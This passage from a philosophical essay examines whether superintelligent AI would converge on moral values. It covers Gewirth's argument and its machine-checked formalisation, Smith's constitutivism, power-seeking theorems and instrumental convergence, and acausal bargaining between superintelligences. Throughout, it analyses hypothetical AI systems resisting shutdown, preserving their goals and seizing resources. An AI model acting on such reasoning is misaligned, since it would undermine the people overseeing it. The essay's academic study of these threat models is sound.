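The second step uses "good" in a deliberately weak sense. A burglar regards his burglary as good in this sense, since otherwise he would not commit it. Freedom means controlling one's behaviour by one's own informed and unforced choice. Well-being covers life, health, food and shelter, then security against harms such as theft and broken promises, and finally whatever expands an agent's abilities, such as education.

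Gewirth calls the resulting rule the *Principle of Generic Consistency*. It requires each agent to respect the freedom and well-being of everyone its actions affect, as well as its own. An agent must also help those who cannot secure these goods themselves, when it can do so without comparable loss to itself. A superintelligence that followed the rule would leave people alive and free, and would probably feed the hungry.

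Gewirth concludes that every rational agent must hold that agents have rights, not that agents actually have them. This is still what a convergence claim needs, provided that agents act on what they must hold.

### From needing something to having a right to it

Step 5 is the disputed step. When I say in step 4 that I "must" have my freedom, I am describing what I need, but step 5 is about what other agents ought to do. A chess player needs to keep her king safe, so she has a reason to resist every attack on it. But she does not think that her opponent ought to stop attacking, because her need gives her opponent no reason to spare the king.

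Gewirth replies that an agent who denied having the right would be accepting that others may leave her without freedom and well-being. By step 4 she cannot accept this, so she contradicts herself. But not accepting something can mean either fighting it or judging it wrong, and a machine could fight interference without judging what others may do. It might regard people who try to switch it off as a sailor regards a storm, as a danger to prepare for rather than something to blame.

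Steps 6 and 7 look safer, though a superintelligence has an obvious way of resisting them. It could claim that it has its right because it is exceptionally intelligent, in which case humans would not share the right. Gewirth replies that such an agent would have to say that it would lose the right if it became less intelligent. Yet it would still be an agent that needs freedom and well-being, and by step 5 it would still have to claim a right to them. This is a good answer, but it relies on step 5 again, so someone who has rejected that step has no reason to accept it.

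Beyleveld, who wrote the standard book-length defence of Gewirth's claim, concedes in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012) that the claim has met "widespread scepticism".

### Morality as a theorem

András Kornai was the first to propose using Gewirth's argument to make AI safe. His *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014) uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean artificial agents at least as autonomous and rational as humans. Kornai thinks a clever enough machine could get round any physical safeguard, but not a theorem. No machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, for example, however intelligent it is and whatever its goals. He aims to bind machines to morality in the same way. If Gewirth's argument proves free of error, he writes, it will "trump" the orthogonality thesis for every machine able to understand it.

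The comparison with geometry fails in an important respect, because a machine that tries to kill everyone may succeed, whereas one that tries to square the circle will fail whatever it believes. At most, Gewirth's argument shows that the killer would hold inconsistent commitments.

Kornai admits that the pain of contradiction is relatively mild, since people put up with it whenever they eat cheesecake that they know they shouldn't. Part of Kornai's proposed solution is competition, in which more rational machines restrain less rational ones. To guarantee that the moral machines would win, Kornai would need a further theorem, that no system of logic can outperform one containing Gewirth's proof unless it also proves Gewirth's conclusion. Nobody has proved this theorem, and Kornai calls this part of the paper speculative.

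*Safety without alignment*, a later paper by Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), returns to this idea. It argues that values humans train into a machine may fade as it develops, whereas its rationality can only increase, so tying its ethics to its rationality is safer. This is sensible advice if rationality includes Gewirth's principle. Otherwise, it means relying on the part of the machine that is neutral according to the orthogonality thesis.

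### What the computer checked

Kornai had called for a formal version of the proof that a computer could check. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) supplied one in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every step of a proof and can help find missing steps. Benzmüller had already used such programs to check versions of Gödel's ontological argument, as Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019) recount in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*.

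The first version proved that each agent, from its own standpoint, has a right to its own freedom and well-being. A stronger version, added in April 2019, proved that each agent must also grant this right to every other agent. A laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second.

To make the argument valid, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated as such:

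| Added premise | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| Whatever is an agent is essentially an agent. | Anything that counts as an agent from its own standpoint counts as one from everyone's. |
| If something is possible, and is a priori good for an agent, then it ought to be so. | Turns the agent's need into an obligation. |
| Any agent might have freedom and well-being, and might lack them. | Meets a rule of the logic, which allows obligations only where things could go either way. |
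| If something ought to be so, then it ought to be achievable. | Turns "I ought to have freedom" into "I ought to be able to have it". |
| Someone is interfering with a thing exactly when circumstances make it impossible. | Turns that into an obligation on everyone not to interfere. |

The second premise contains the disputed step. Slightly simplified, it reads:

◇φ → O(φ | □Good(a, φ))

Here φ is some state of affairs, such as my having freedom, and a is an agent. O(φ | σ) means that φ ought to be so given σ, and the box means roughly "knowable a priori". The letter a appears inside "Good" but is not attached to O, so the premise moves from φ being good *for me* to φ being something that ought to be so, without specifying whose obligation it is. In the proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the premise as the weakest such premise they could come up with.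 Anyone who rejected Gewirth's fifth step will reject this premise for the same reason, but can now point to the exact line they dispute.

Two of the other premises also matter for machines. Kornai worried that a superintelligence might not recognise humans as agents, just as people who believed that goldfish had a three-second memory saw them as little automata. The first premise of the formal version rules this out. The premise about interference, taken literally, oddly implies that if an avalanche makes someone's well-being impossible, somebody must be interfering with that person's well-being.

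The computer verified that the conclusion follows from the premises. A second program showed that the premises are consistent by finding a small model, with one individual and two possible worlds, in which they are all true. Neither result shows that the premises are true of real agents, or that the symbols capture what Gewirth meant by "good" and "right". Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they did not set out to defend the theory.

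Their proof also falls short of what Kornai wanted, a derivation from logic alone. Unless the proof's added premises are truths of logic, a machine can reject one of them without contradicting itself.

### Smith's ideal agent

Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, gives a different derivation, based on what an ideal agent would want rather than on anyone claiming a right. Smith defines an agent by two capacities, to know what the world is like and to realise its desires in it. An *ideal* agent has both capacities to the maximum and has them robustly, meaning that it would still have them if things had gone somewhat differently.

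Suppose an agent knows everything it could know today and gets everything it wants. It might still lose these capacities by tomorrow, for instance if it wanted to deceive itself. If it keeps them only because it happens to have no such desire, they are fragile. Smith concludes that an ideal agent must have two final desires simply because it is ideal: to have these capacities, and not to interfere with its own later use of them.

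Other agents pose a similar threat to an ideal agent. They could deceive it or frustrate its plans, and it may need their help to develop its powers. So an ideal agent has to live among other ideal agents, who all want everyone to have these capacities and do not want to interfere with anyone's use of them. Smith adds that what any ordinary agent has reason to do depends on what its ideal counterpart would want it to do in its situation. It follows that every agent has a reason to help others, a reason not to interfere with them, and otherwise a reason to do whatever it likes.

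This would protect more beings than Gewirth's argument, because infants and many animals also know and want things. It is aimed at followers of Hume, who think that no final desire is more rational than another. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith rejects his own earlier explanation of how one could criticise such desires and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

The derivation is weakest where it moves from robust powers to final desires. A paperclip-maker would look after its memory to make paperclips, and would do the same if it wanted staples instead. Its powers do not depend on one particular preference, so it is unclear why it must also value them for their own sake. Smith can answer that some agents could better achieve their goals by deceiving themselves. A machine that wanted only pleasant experiences, for example, might get more of them by believing comforting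 falsehoods. This shows why some agents would need the extra desires to stay capable, but not why every agent would.

### Bukoski's critique

*A Critique of Smith’s Constitutivism* (Bukoski 2016) is the most sustained criticism, and concerns earlier versions of the argument. In *Functional Constitutivism’s Misunderstood Resources*, Lindeman summarises the main objections and defends Smith against them, but is unconvinced that the project succeeds.

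Bukoski objects first that "ideal" has two meanings. An ideal agent may be an excellent specimen of its kind, as a sharp knife is an ideal knife, or it may be a fully rational adviser whose wishes settle what one has reason to do. Showing that the excellent specimen has a certain desire does not show that the adviser has it. Lindeman replies that a good adviser must form true beliefs about what is worth wanting, and not merely by luck, so the desires that protect an agent's ability to think make it a better adviser.

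Bukoski also questions why an ideal agent should have to stay ideal. A good missile destroys itself on reaching its target, and nobody thinks it defective for that. Lindeman answers that an agent's task, unlike a missile's, does not end. Telling a joke is finished after the punch line, but spending time with friends has no such point of completion. Realising one's deepest desires, such as caring for a family or staying healthy, is more like spending time with friends.

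This may be true of people, but Smith's agents are supposed to realise their desires whatever those desires are, and some desires can be fully satisfied. Bostrom's machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay would be finished once it had counted them, which makes it more like the missile than the friend.

Finally, Bukoski thinks that Smith treats other people as if they were one's own future self, which seems to assume the moral impartiality that Smith was supposed to prove. Lindeman replies that Smith needs only the premise that agents depend on one another. Nobody can know in advance whose help they will need, so the safest desire is to help everybody and hinder nobody.

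A superintelligence might well reason differently. It is very unlikely ever to depend on a particular villager, and helping other agents become more capable could create rivals. Lindeman concedes in a footnote that Smith has to explain why helping someone who later gets in one's way does not count as undermining oneself. On the first point, Lindeman says that an ideal agent must be ready for every possibility, however improbable. That ideal is so demanding that a mind could fall well short of it and still greatly outperform every human.

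### Building desires into the ideal

This reasoning resembles an ontological argument, though Smith does not draw the comparison. Smith puts helpful desires into the description of an ideal agent, much as Descartes put existence into the description of a perfect being. But Smith argues for the addition instead of just stipulating it, so Plantinga is a closer parallel. Plantinga's maximally great being must be powerful and good in every possible world, and Smith's ideal agent must keep its powers across a range of nearby ones. A critic of either argument can accept the rest of the ideal but reject the demand for stability, and then the conclusion does not follow.

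Smith's ideal even requires something to exist, since an agent can be ideal only if there are other ideal agents. But Smith does not infer that any ideal agents exist. He uses the ideal as a standard for actual agents, and a standard can be useful even if nothing meets it. The parallel therefore does not refute him, but it does show that his conclusion predicts how machines will behave only if a superintelligence would be ideal in his sense. The definition of a superintelligence requires only that it be very capable. On Smith's view, a superintelligence that fell short of the ideal would have reasons to help people, and others could rightly criticise it for ignoring those reasons, but it might still ignore them.

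### Why be an agent?

In 2006 Enoch raised an objection that applies to every form of constitutivism. Suppose nothing counts as an agent unless it has a certain aim. A being without that aim can reply that it is content to be a *shmagent*, something very like an agent but without the aim, and carry on as before. The rules of chess give someone a reason to move a bishop diagonally only if they have a reason to play chess. Enoch argues that the norms of agency likewise give reasons only to those who have a reason to be agents.

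Constitutivists usually answer that agency is inescapable. A chess player can quit the game, but someone who wonders whether to be an agent, and looks for reasons on either side, is already deliberating as an agent, so they cannot make the choice from a neutral position.

Enoch replies that being unable to escape something does not give a person a reason to care about it. If kidnappers forced a man to play chess for the rest of his life, he could still ask why he should try to win, and telling him that he can't stop playing would not give him a reason.

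Hille Paakkunainen argues in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* (2018) that this exchange is irrelevant. Constitutivists claim that agents have certain reasons because of what agency is, and she argues that this could be true even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. This seems right as a defence of constitutivism, though, as she says, it does not show that any particular version succeeds.

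It does not help the case for convergence, however. Humans may be unable to stop being agents, but an engineer could build a shmagent from the start. Any norms built into agency apply to agents, and it is an open question whether every machine that could outwit us would be one. Enoch's objection is therefore more serious for predictions about AI than for the theory it was aimed at.

### Coherent eccentrics

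The philosopher Sharon Street accepts that some norms come with having values at all. For example, someone who claims to value an end but knowingly takes no interest in the means to it does not really value it. But she denies that anything moral follows from having values. She supports this with imaginary characters she calls *ideally coherent eccentrics*. One is Parfit's person who doesn't mind agony on future Tuesdays. Another is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer and makes no mistakes of fact or logic. Street concludes that this Caligula has no reason not to.

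If such a Caligula is possible, then acting does not commit every agent to moral values. But Gewirth would deny that he is coherent, since in acting he must claim a right that he denies to his victims. Calling him coherent does not settle this, because a short description of him would be unlikely to reveal a contradiction that Gewirth's full argument takes some 380 pages to derive. The formal proof is better evidence for Street, because Caligula can escape it by rejecting the premise that whatever is necessarily good for him ought to be so, and nothing in the proof shows that rejecting it is incoherent.

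### Would a superintelligence be the right kind of agent?

AI researchers often call something an agent if it chooses actions according to how well they serve its goal, a definition that a chess program meets. Gewirth's agent also thinks of itself as "I", regards its purposes as worthwhile and makes claims on others. Smith's notion of an agent requires less than Gewirth's, but his notion of an ideal agent requires at least as much.

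Kornai tries to bridge the gap by setting a very low standard for free choice. Kornai holds that a machine has the essential features of agency if its computation is nondeterministic in the technical sense, meaning that it may have more than one possible next step. It is hard to see why having several possible next steps would make a machine value its freedom, let alone claim a right to it.

Elsewhere in the paper, Kornai sets a much higher standard for agency. Kornai says that something which goes through the same motions without a voluntarily chosen goal is an instrument, not an agent, and that Gewirth's argument does not apply to instruments. On this account, a machine with an irresistible drive is also an instrument, and its maker is responsible for what it does. But Bostrom is worried about a machine that cannot help pursuing paperclips, and by Kornai's own standard the argument does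 not apply to it. Kornai also notes that a loose coalition of AI systems might deny that there is any single "I" to which the argument applies.

*What might superintelligences value?*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog, suggests that the argument may matter most for machines that people try to make friendly. A machine could be extremely good at getting its way without being rational in any richer sense. But to look after us reliably, it would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have goals and see them thwarted, so it would have to be a rational agent. If Kant was right, the values of such agents will converge, but the post warns that they might converge on some higher purpose for which humans do not matter.

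Even a machine with a rich sense of itself could reject Gewirth's third step, which assumes that an agent wants to achieve its purpose *itself*. The machine on Boracay wants the sand to be counted, no matter who or what counts it. If a better counter came along, the machine could hand over the job and let people switch it off without losing anything by its own standards. It would value its freedom and well-being only for as long as they helped with the counting, so it would have no need to claim a right to them.

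## Do all powerful agents have the same instrumental reasons?

The sand-counting machine has a reason to keep running until a better counter takes over, at which point it would let people switch it off. A machine that makes paperclips or calculates digits of pi also has a reason to keep running. Supporters of the orthogonality thesis base their own convergence claim on this observation. Their claim is only about means, so it doesn't depend on moral truths or a special theory of agency.

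### Five useful means

Stephen Omohundro set out the idea in 2008. He started from microeconomics rather than guesses about machine psychology, as *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts. A system that pursues a goal efficiently will protect itself even if nobody programmed it to, because a destroyed system makes no further progress towards almost any objective. Omohundro called such tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. Nobody would say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, for example, though most have good reason to.

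Bostrom's own list has five items, each with exceptions that he mostly points out himself:

| Means | Why it would help | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal. | A copy or successor would do the work just as well. |
| Keeping the same final goals | A future self with the same goals will go on working for them. | Others will make a deal only with an agent that changes its goals. |
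| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions. | Thinking is costly and reliable advice is available. |
| Better technology | It gets more out of the same materials. | It costs more to develop than it would bring in. |
| Resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any project. | Rivals already hold everything within reach. |

Some lists of instrumental goals are longer. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) includes "counterfeit utility prevention", which would stop a paperclip-maker from tampering with its own paperclip counter.

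The claim about resources is the most alarming, and Bostrom defends it even for modest goals. Suppose a machine's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. It could use more equipment to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the machine would continue if it had nothing better to do and checking had no downside. A machine whose goals concerned only its home planet could likewise use materials from other solar systems to defend it.

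All this depends on the agent having a suitable goal. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a final goal "that extends some way into the future". An agent that only wants to press a button this instant gains nothing by surviving, and one that wants to destroy itself has a reason not to survive. These cases don't refute the instrumental convergence thesis, which concerns only what is likely for a wide range of goals. That makes it much more modest than the claim that every advanced mind must be moral. But saying that something holds for most goals still requires a way of counting goals.

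### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) supplied a way of counting, using a standard model from machine learning called the Markov decision process. The model has a finite set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the action determines either the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

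Here is a simple case. An agent can go left or right. Left leads to a single end state, A, where it stays for ever. Right leads to a junction, from which it can choose any of three end states, B, C or D. The agent is patient, so only the end state matters to it. Now draw the four rewards independently from one continuous distribution, which makes ties so unlikely that we can ignore them. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so

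P(right is optimal) = P(the best state is B, C or D) = 3/4.

If A is the state of being switched off, staying on is best for three quarters of random goals, even though none of those goals includes survival.

Turner and colleagues start with any reward function and consider every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states, so their theorem doesn't require the rewards to be drawn independently. Four different rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, and the highest lands on A in 6 of them and to the right in the other 18. More generally, when the end states on one side include a copy of those on the other, at least as many reshufflings favour the larger side as the smaller. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by the ghosts is stuck on one "game over" screen, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of situations. Most reward functions therefore make it best to avoid dying immediately,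 although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

The theorem defines a state's power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, while a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3. Seeking power in this sense isn't always worthwhile, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which it is a detour for most reward functions.

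The agents in the theorem choose perfectly, which no real machine does. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the result to many imperfect ways of choosing, as long as changing the agent's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another.

### How the description changes the number

The figure of 3/4 depends on there being exactly four end states. Suppose an agent that goes left can also choose to shut down at noon, at one or at two, and its goals might distinguish between these times. Each side then has three end states, and the probability that going right is best falls to 1/2. With nine possible times, it falls to 1/4. If instead the agent's goals do not distinguish between B, C and D, and count them all as "still running", the probability is again 1/2. The machine and its controls are the same in every case, and only the differences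 that matter to its goals change.

A defender can reply that a realistic description would favour staying on. A running machine can choose among many ways the world might go, but once it shuts down, the world keeps changing without its having any choice. I find this persuasive about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't give a particular number, and it relies on facts about what running machines can do.

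The weights on different goals also matter. Suppose the designers succeed half the time in building a machine that likes state A best, and otherwise produce a random goal. The probability that going right is best is then half of 3/4, or 3/8. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives every reshuffling equal weight, although some goals are more likely than others and designers usually try to specify good ones. They add that it may be hard to specify a goal that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. A critic who was free to choose the weights could reverse the result, as in a parody argument.

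The argument also assumes that the agent is patient. An agent that cared only about the next state would compare only A and the junction. If the rewards at both are drawn from the same distribution, that agent is as likely to go left as right.

### Good to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that Bostrom infers what an agent will probably pursue from what would be useful for it to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but he isn't trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad makes the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

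The obvious reply is that acquiring money, energy and so on would have few downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. That is fair, but a more capable agent would also fail less often, whatever it wanted, and that should make ambitious plans more attractive to it.

Gallow then imagines a superintelligence called Sia with randomly chosen desires about complete ways the world might go, including what Sia herself does. He calculates that in a single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to leave people alone and the other is to seize everything they own. With three actions, each has at least a 25% chance of being the one she picks.

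Random desires do favour some kinds of action, however, including those with predictable results. If an action is certain to lead to one outcome, its value to Sia is a single random draw. If it might lead to any of ten outcomes, its value is an average, and averages are rarely extreme. The predictable action is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst option. Gallow sees no reason to think that getting cleverer or richer makes the future more predictable for Sia, and suspects that getting cleverer may make it less so.

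Sia also tends to prefer actions that leave her more choices later. This agrees with the left-or-right example, where three of the four plans begin by going right. But an action that leaves her more choices may be less safe. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which, if she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of the plans open to her begin with roulette. If her desires are random, and she picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, then, other things being equal, she is much more likely to play roulette than to take the safe option.

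### Cannibalism and chewing gum

An agent has a reason to seek resources only if getting them would promote its goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative. On the natural reading, promoting a goal means making it more likely, which requires a baseline for comparison. That baseline can't be doing nothing, because doing nothing is sometimes the best way to achieve a goal. For example, a job applicant who would lose the post by chasing it up promotes the goal of getting it by waiting.

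He shows why this matters with a parody about a man called Brett. For almost any goal Brett might have, he is more likely to achieve it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. So almost any goal gives him a reason to eat people. But this is a reason to eat people rather than poison, and it makes him dangerous only if he has no other options.

Almost any agent has a reason to seek enormous resources rather than none. That should not worry us much if the agent can also settle for a moderate amount. It would be more worrying if almost any agent had a reason to seek enormous resources rather than moderate ones, but Sharadin thinks this is false. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now is no more likely to get it with a million dollars than with one dollar, and someone who wants to stay middle-class has a reason to avoid getting the million.

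Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips partly answers this. A machine that is never quite certain it has succeeded can always use a few more resources to make sure. Wanting gum right now leaves no time for checking, but many other limited goals would allow it. Agents with those goals would then have a reason to seek more, though a very weak one that a small drawback or risk would outweigh. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are broadly sympathetic to arguments of this kind, concede that a country may seek power without wiping out its rivals, since it may care at least a little about their people, and that an AI might be similar.

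The gum example is less convincing for goals without a limit, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Sharadin grants that more computers would help with this, but replies that trying to get an extreme number might be riskier than trying to get a moderate one. He also asks why we should expect most superintelligences to have unlimited goals. This second reply seems better to me, because the first depends on how strong the opposition is, and a superintelligence might not face much.

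*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes another difficulty. When an agent has several goals, something that helps with one may not help with the set as a whole. A robot that wants to fetch coffee and obey its owner has a reason to stay on so that it can fetch the coffee, but it would disobey its owner by resisting shutdown.

### Would an agent protect its goals?

Of the means on Bostrom's list, Gallow finds keeping the same goals the most plausible. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and later choose between two prizes, a and b, or change her desires so that she is sure to choose a. There are three possible results: she keeps her desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. If we draw her liking for each result independently from the same continuous distribution, there is a two-in-three chance that the result she likes best is one in which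 she keeps her desires. This is the same as the left-or-right example, except that one side has two end states instead of three.

Gallow also constructs a case in which an agent should change its goals. Sia wants only to press the left button as many times as possible. Pressing it makes her want to press the right button as many times as possible instead, and pressing that one switches her goal back. She can never press the left button if she protects her present goal, but if she lets her goals change, she will alternate, and half of her presses will be of the left button. Bostrom describes less artificial cases. An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others would trust it enough to trade. It might also delete part of a complicated goal if that part used a lot of memory and was unlikely ever to matter.

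Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational when it has a goal and fails to take the means that the goal requires. Suppose that at noon a machine drops its goal of making paperclips. After noon it isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. Dropping the goal might be a mistake about which ends are worth having, but instrumental convergence is supposed to need only rationality about means.

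In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a commenter suspected that the dispute was about words, and was worried about entities that care about something as deeply as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, whatever we call that state. Another reply is that a machine that knows at eleven that its goal will change at noon still wants paperclips at eleven, and can foresee that there will be fewer of them. If it ranks its options by the number of paperclips they lead to, it will try to prevent the change. Southan and colleagues may be right that it is not irrational for a goal simply to lapse, but their argument looks weaker against a planner with advance warning, which is the kind of machine Bostrom has in mind.

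### What follows without knowing the goals

Tarsney asks how much of the thesis holds if we assume almost nothing about an agent's goals. He assumes only that the agent maximises expected utility, that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes, and that we have no more reason to expect it to value one outcome than another. In his sense, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of *lotteries*, or ways of distributing probability over outcomes.

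In the strongest version, the more powerful position gives an agent every lottery that the weaker one does, plus some room to shift probability from any outcome to any other. An agent that prefers some outcome to another will then always choose the more powerful position, because it can take the best lottery that the weaker position offers and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. This conclusion is necessary, follows by reasoning alone, and doesn't depend on how anyone counts goals.

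Gallow warned that a claim like this can become uninteresting, because if "power" is defined as the ability to get what one wants without sacrifice, power is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that his result shows more, since it implies that an agent will accept some risk or sacrifice to reach the more powerful position. The result also helps explain the value of survival. A living agent can usually choose to do nothing, which brings about whatever would have happened if it had died, and it has other options as well. This argument leaves out the possibility that people would treat an idle machine differently from a dead one.

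But real choices nearly always involve gaining some possibilities and losing others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what such agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one terrible prefers the first position, which guarantees a perfect outcome, while the second gives only a 5/6 chance of one. If only one outcome is any good, the agent prefers the second position, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome rather than 1/3. Which position attracts more agents therefore depends on whether most of them would be satisfied with many of the outcomes or only a few.

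The problem largely disappears for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that tempting unless they already expected to do very well without it or getting it required too great a sacrifice. If superintelligences live among many others of similar strength, we may learn little from the result about what they will do. Some might dislike seizing power in itself, in which case we couldn't claim that all of them must seek it. Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others.

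The a priori part of instrumental convergence is therefore conditional and rather weak. If an agent cares about outcomes and doesn't mind how it reaches them, it will choose a position that is better in every direction when it can do so without giving anything up. Bostrom's prediction about superintelligence also requires machines whose goals extend into the future and are hard to satisfy, and surroundings in which seizing resources takes little sacrifice and is likely to work. Those conditions depend on how people build the machines and what the machines will face, and Gallow is right that such dangers are "not easily identified from the armchair".

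## Would superintelligences in separate universes agree on one set of values?

Gallow's Sia never has to bargain with anyone. But a superintelligence that met others as strong as itself might do better by making a deal than by fighting. Some writers argue that superintelligences could make such deals even between universes that have no effect on each other, so that minds with very different final goals would end up serving the same values.

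The boldest version is Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). Alexander, a blogger, published it on April Fools' Day and offered it as speculation. He concludes that there is an "all-powerful, all-knowing logically necessary entity" identical to the moral law. Unlike others who argue for convergence, he claims that something exists and had to exist, which brings his argument much closer to those of Anselm and Plantinga.

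### A deal between strangers

Alexander starts with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way get $1 each when they could have had $3.

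Now suppose each player has a computer that perfectly simulates the other's brain. Each can check whether the other would accept the deal "I'll cooperate if you will" and stick to it. If both would, they cooperate. Neither can cheat, because the other would have foreseen it. This is called acausal trade because no signal passes between the rooms.

There is an obvious difficulty. To predict you, I have to predict your prediction of me, which includes my prediction of you, and a simulation that contained itself would never finish. Agents that know each other's decision rules can get round this by proving things about each other instead. Let x be "both agents cooperate", and let □ mean "it is provable that" instead of "necessarily". Suppose each agent cooperates if it can prove □x → x, meaning that if their cooperation is provable, it will happen. Their rules then guarantee that

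□(□x → x) → x

and x follows in a few steps:

1. If x is true, then so is □x → x, because a conditional with a true second half is true.
2. So if x is provable, □x → x is provable too.
3. By the agents' rules, if □x → x is provable, then x is true.
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, if x is provable, then x is true. That is □x → x.
5. The agents have now proved □x → x, so by their rules both cooperate.

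The argument refers to itself without going on for ever. It does require each agent to know exactly how the other decides.

### Merging instead of fighting

Alexander next imagines that humans build a machine whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, while aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. Both machines can work out that the paperclip-maker would have a 60% chance of winning a war. But a war would waste resources, and the loser might wreck everything out of spite. The two could instead rewrite themselves as a single successor that pursues a 60–40 mixture of their goals.

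An invented example shows why this might be better than dividing the universe. Suppose there are 100 units of ore. Half of it can make two paperclips or one thumbtack per unit, and the other half can make one paperclip or two thumbtacks per unit. A war would destroy a tenth of each half.

| Arrangement | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| War (average result) | 81 | 54 |
| Divide each kind of ore 60–40 | 90 | 60 |
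| Merge, and use each ore for what it makes best | 100 | 100 |

Both machines do best by merging, but a "60–40 mixture" can mean different things. If the successor maximises 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks, then with these ores it produces the output in the last row of the table. But if every unit of ore made either product equally well, each unit would score 0.6 as a paperclip and 0.4 as a thumbtack, so the successor would make only paperclips. The thumbtack machine would have done better to fight. It should accept the merger only if the successor promises it a share of the output, or draws lots with a 40% chance of making only thumbtacks. The odds of winning a war don't determine which kind of mixture the two machines should adopt.

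### Paying after the coin has landed

The argument next uses a puzzle called *counterfactual mugging*. God tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid him $5 had it landed heads. His predictions are always right. The coin lands heads, and he asks for $5.

Paying gets you nothing once the coin has been tossed, but before the toss, being someone who pays was worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $5 = $499,997.50 on average, so anyone designing a machine for such situations would make it pay. Alexander then imagines a poor person asking a rich one for charity, arguing that the poor one would have given if their positions were reversed. He thinks this gets us "most of the way to morality", though he admits that he skips some complications, such as whether the poor person can really predict what the rich one would do.

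### The pact

Alexander takes the setting from the physicist Max Tegmark. On this view, every consistent mathematical structure exists as a universe, and simpler ones exist "more" in some sense. The full argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Every universe that mathematics allows exists.
2. In many of them, a civilisation builds a superintelligence that takes complete control of its universe.
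3. These superintelligences can work out from first principles what the others are like and what they want.
4. They gain by trading. One that cares about sentient beings might make paperclips out of an uninhabited star, and in return a paperclip-maker elsewhere might spare a small civilisation.
5. Merging values is more efficient than arranging every trade separately, and joining always pays. So every sane superintelligence joins one pact and adopts the average of its members' values.
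6. The powerful members give the weak ones extra weight, for the same reason that one should pay God the $5.
7. So the pact maximises the total utility of its members, meaning the degree to which they all get what they want. According to utilitarians, this is what morality requires.

Alexander also borrows an idea from Armstrong to explain how the pact might reward good people after death by copying their minds into a simulation, but the main argument does not depend on it.

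The pact is meant to be necessary because mathematics is. Nobody could have made 7 a composite number, and if universes are mathematical objects, nobody could have prevented these minds from existing either. Like Plantinga, whom he doesn't mention, Alexander moves from what is possible to what is actual. But he needs neither a special definition nor the S5 rule, because in his multiverse whatever is mathematically possible is actual. An opponent who accepts that superintelligence is possible therefore has to dispute the multiverse or the bargaining. (If the minds exist necessarily, their decisions may be necessary too, which makes it odd to say that they choose to join.)

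Calling the entity "all-powerful" is an exaggeration, because Alexander says it has no direct power in universes that no member of the pact controls, which presumably include ours.

### From bargaining power to equal concern

The argument through step 5 allows members to have influence in proportion to their strength, as in the 60–40 merger, so a weak civilisation might get almost nothing. Alexander introduces equal concern only at step 6, and tentatively. He says that members "might" see their situation as a counterfactual mugging, and that equal weights might also make the pact easier to calculate.

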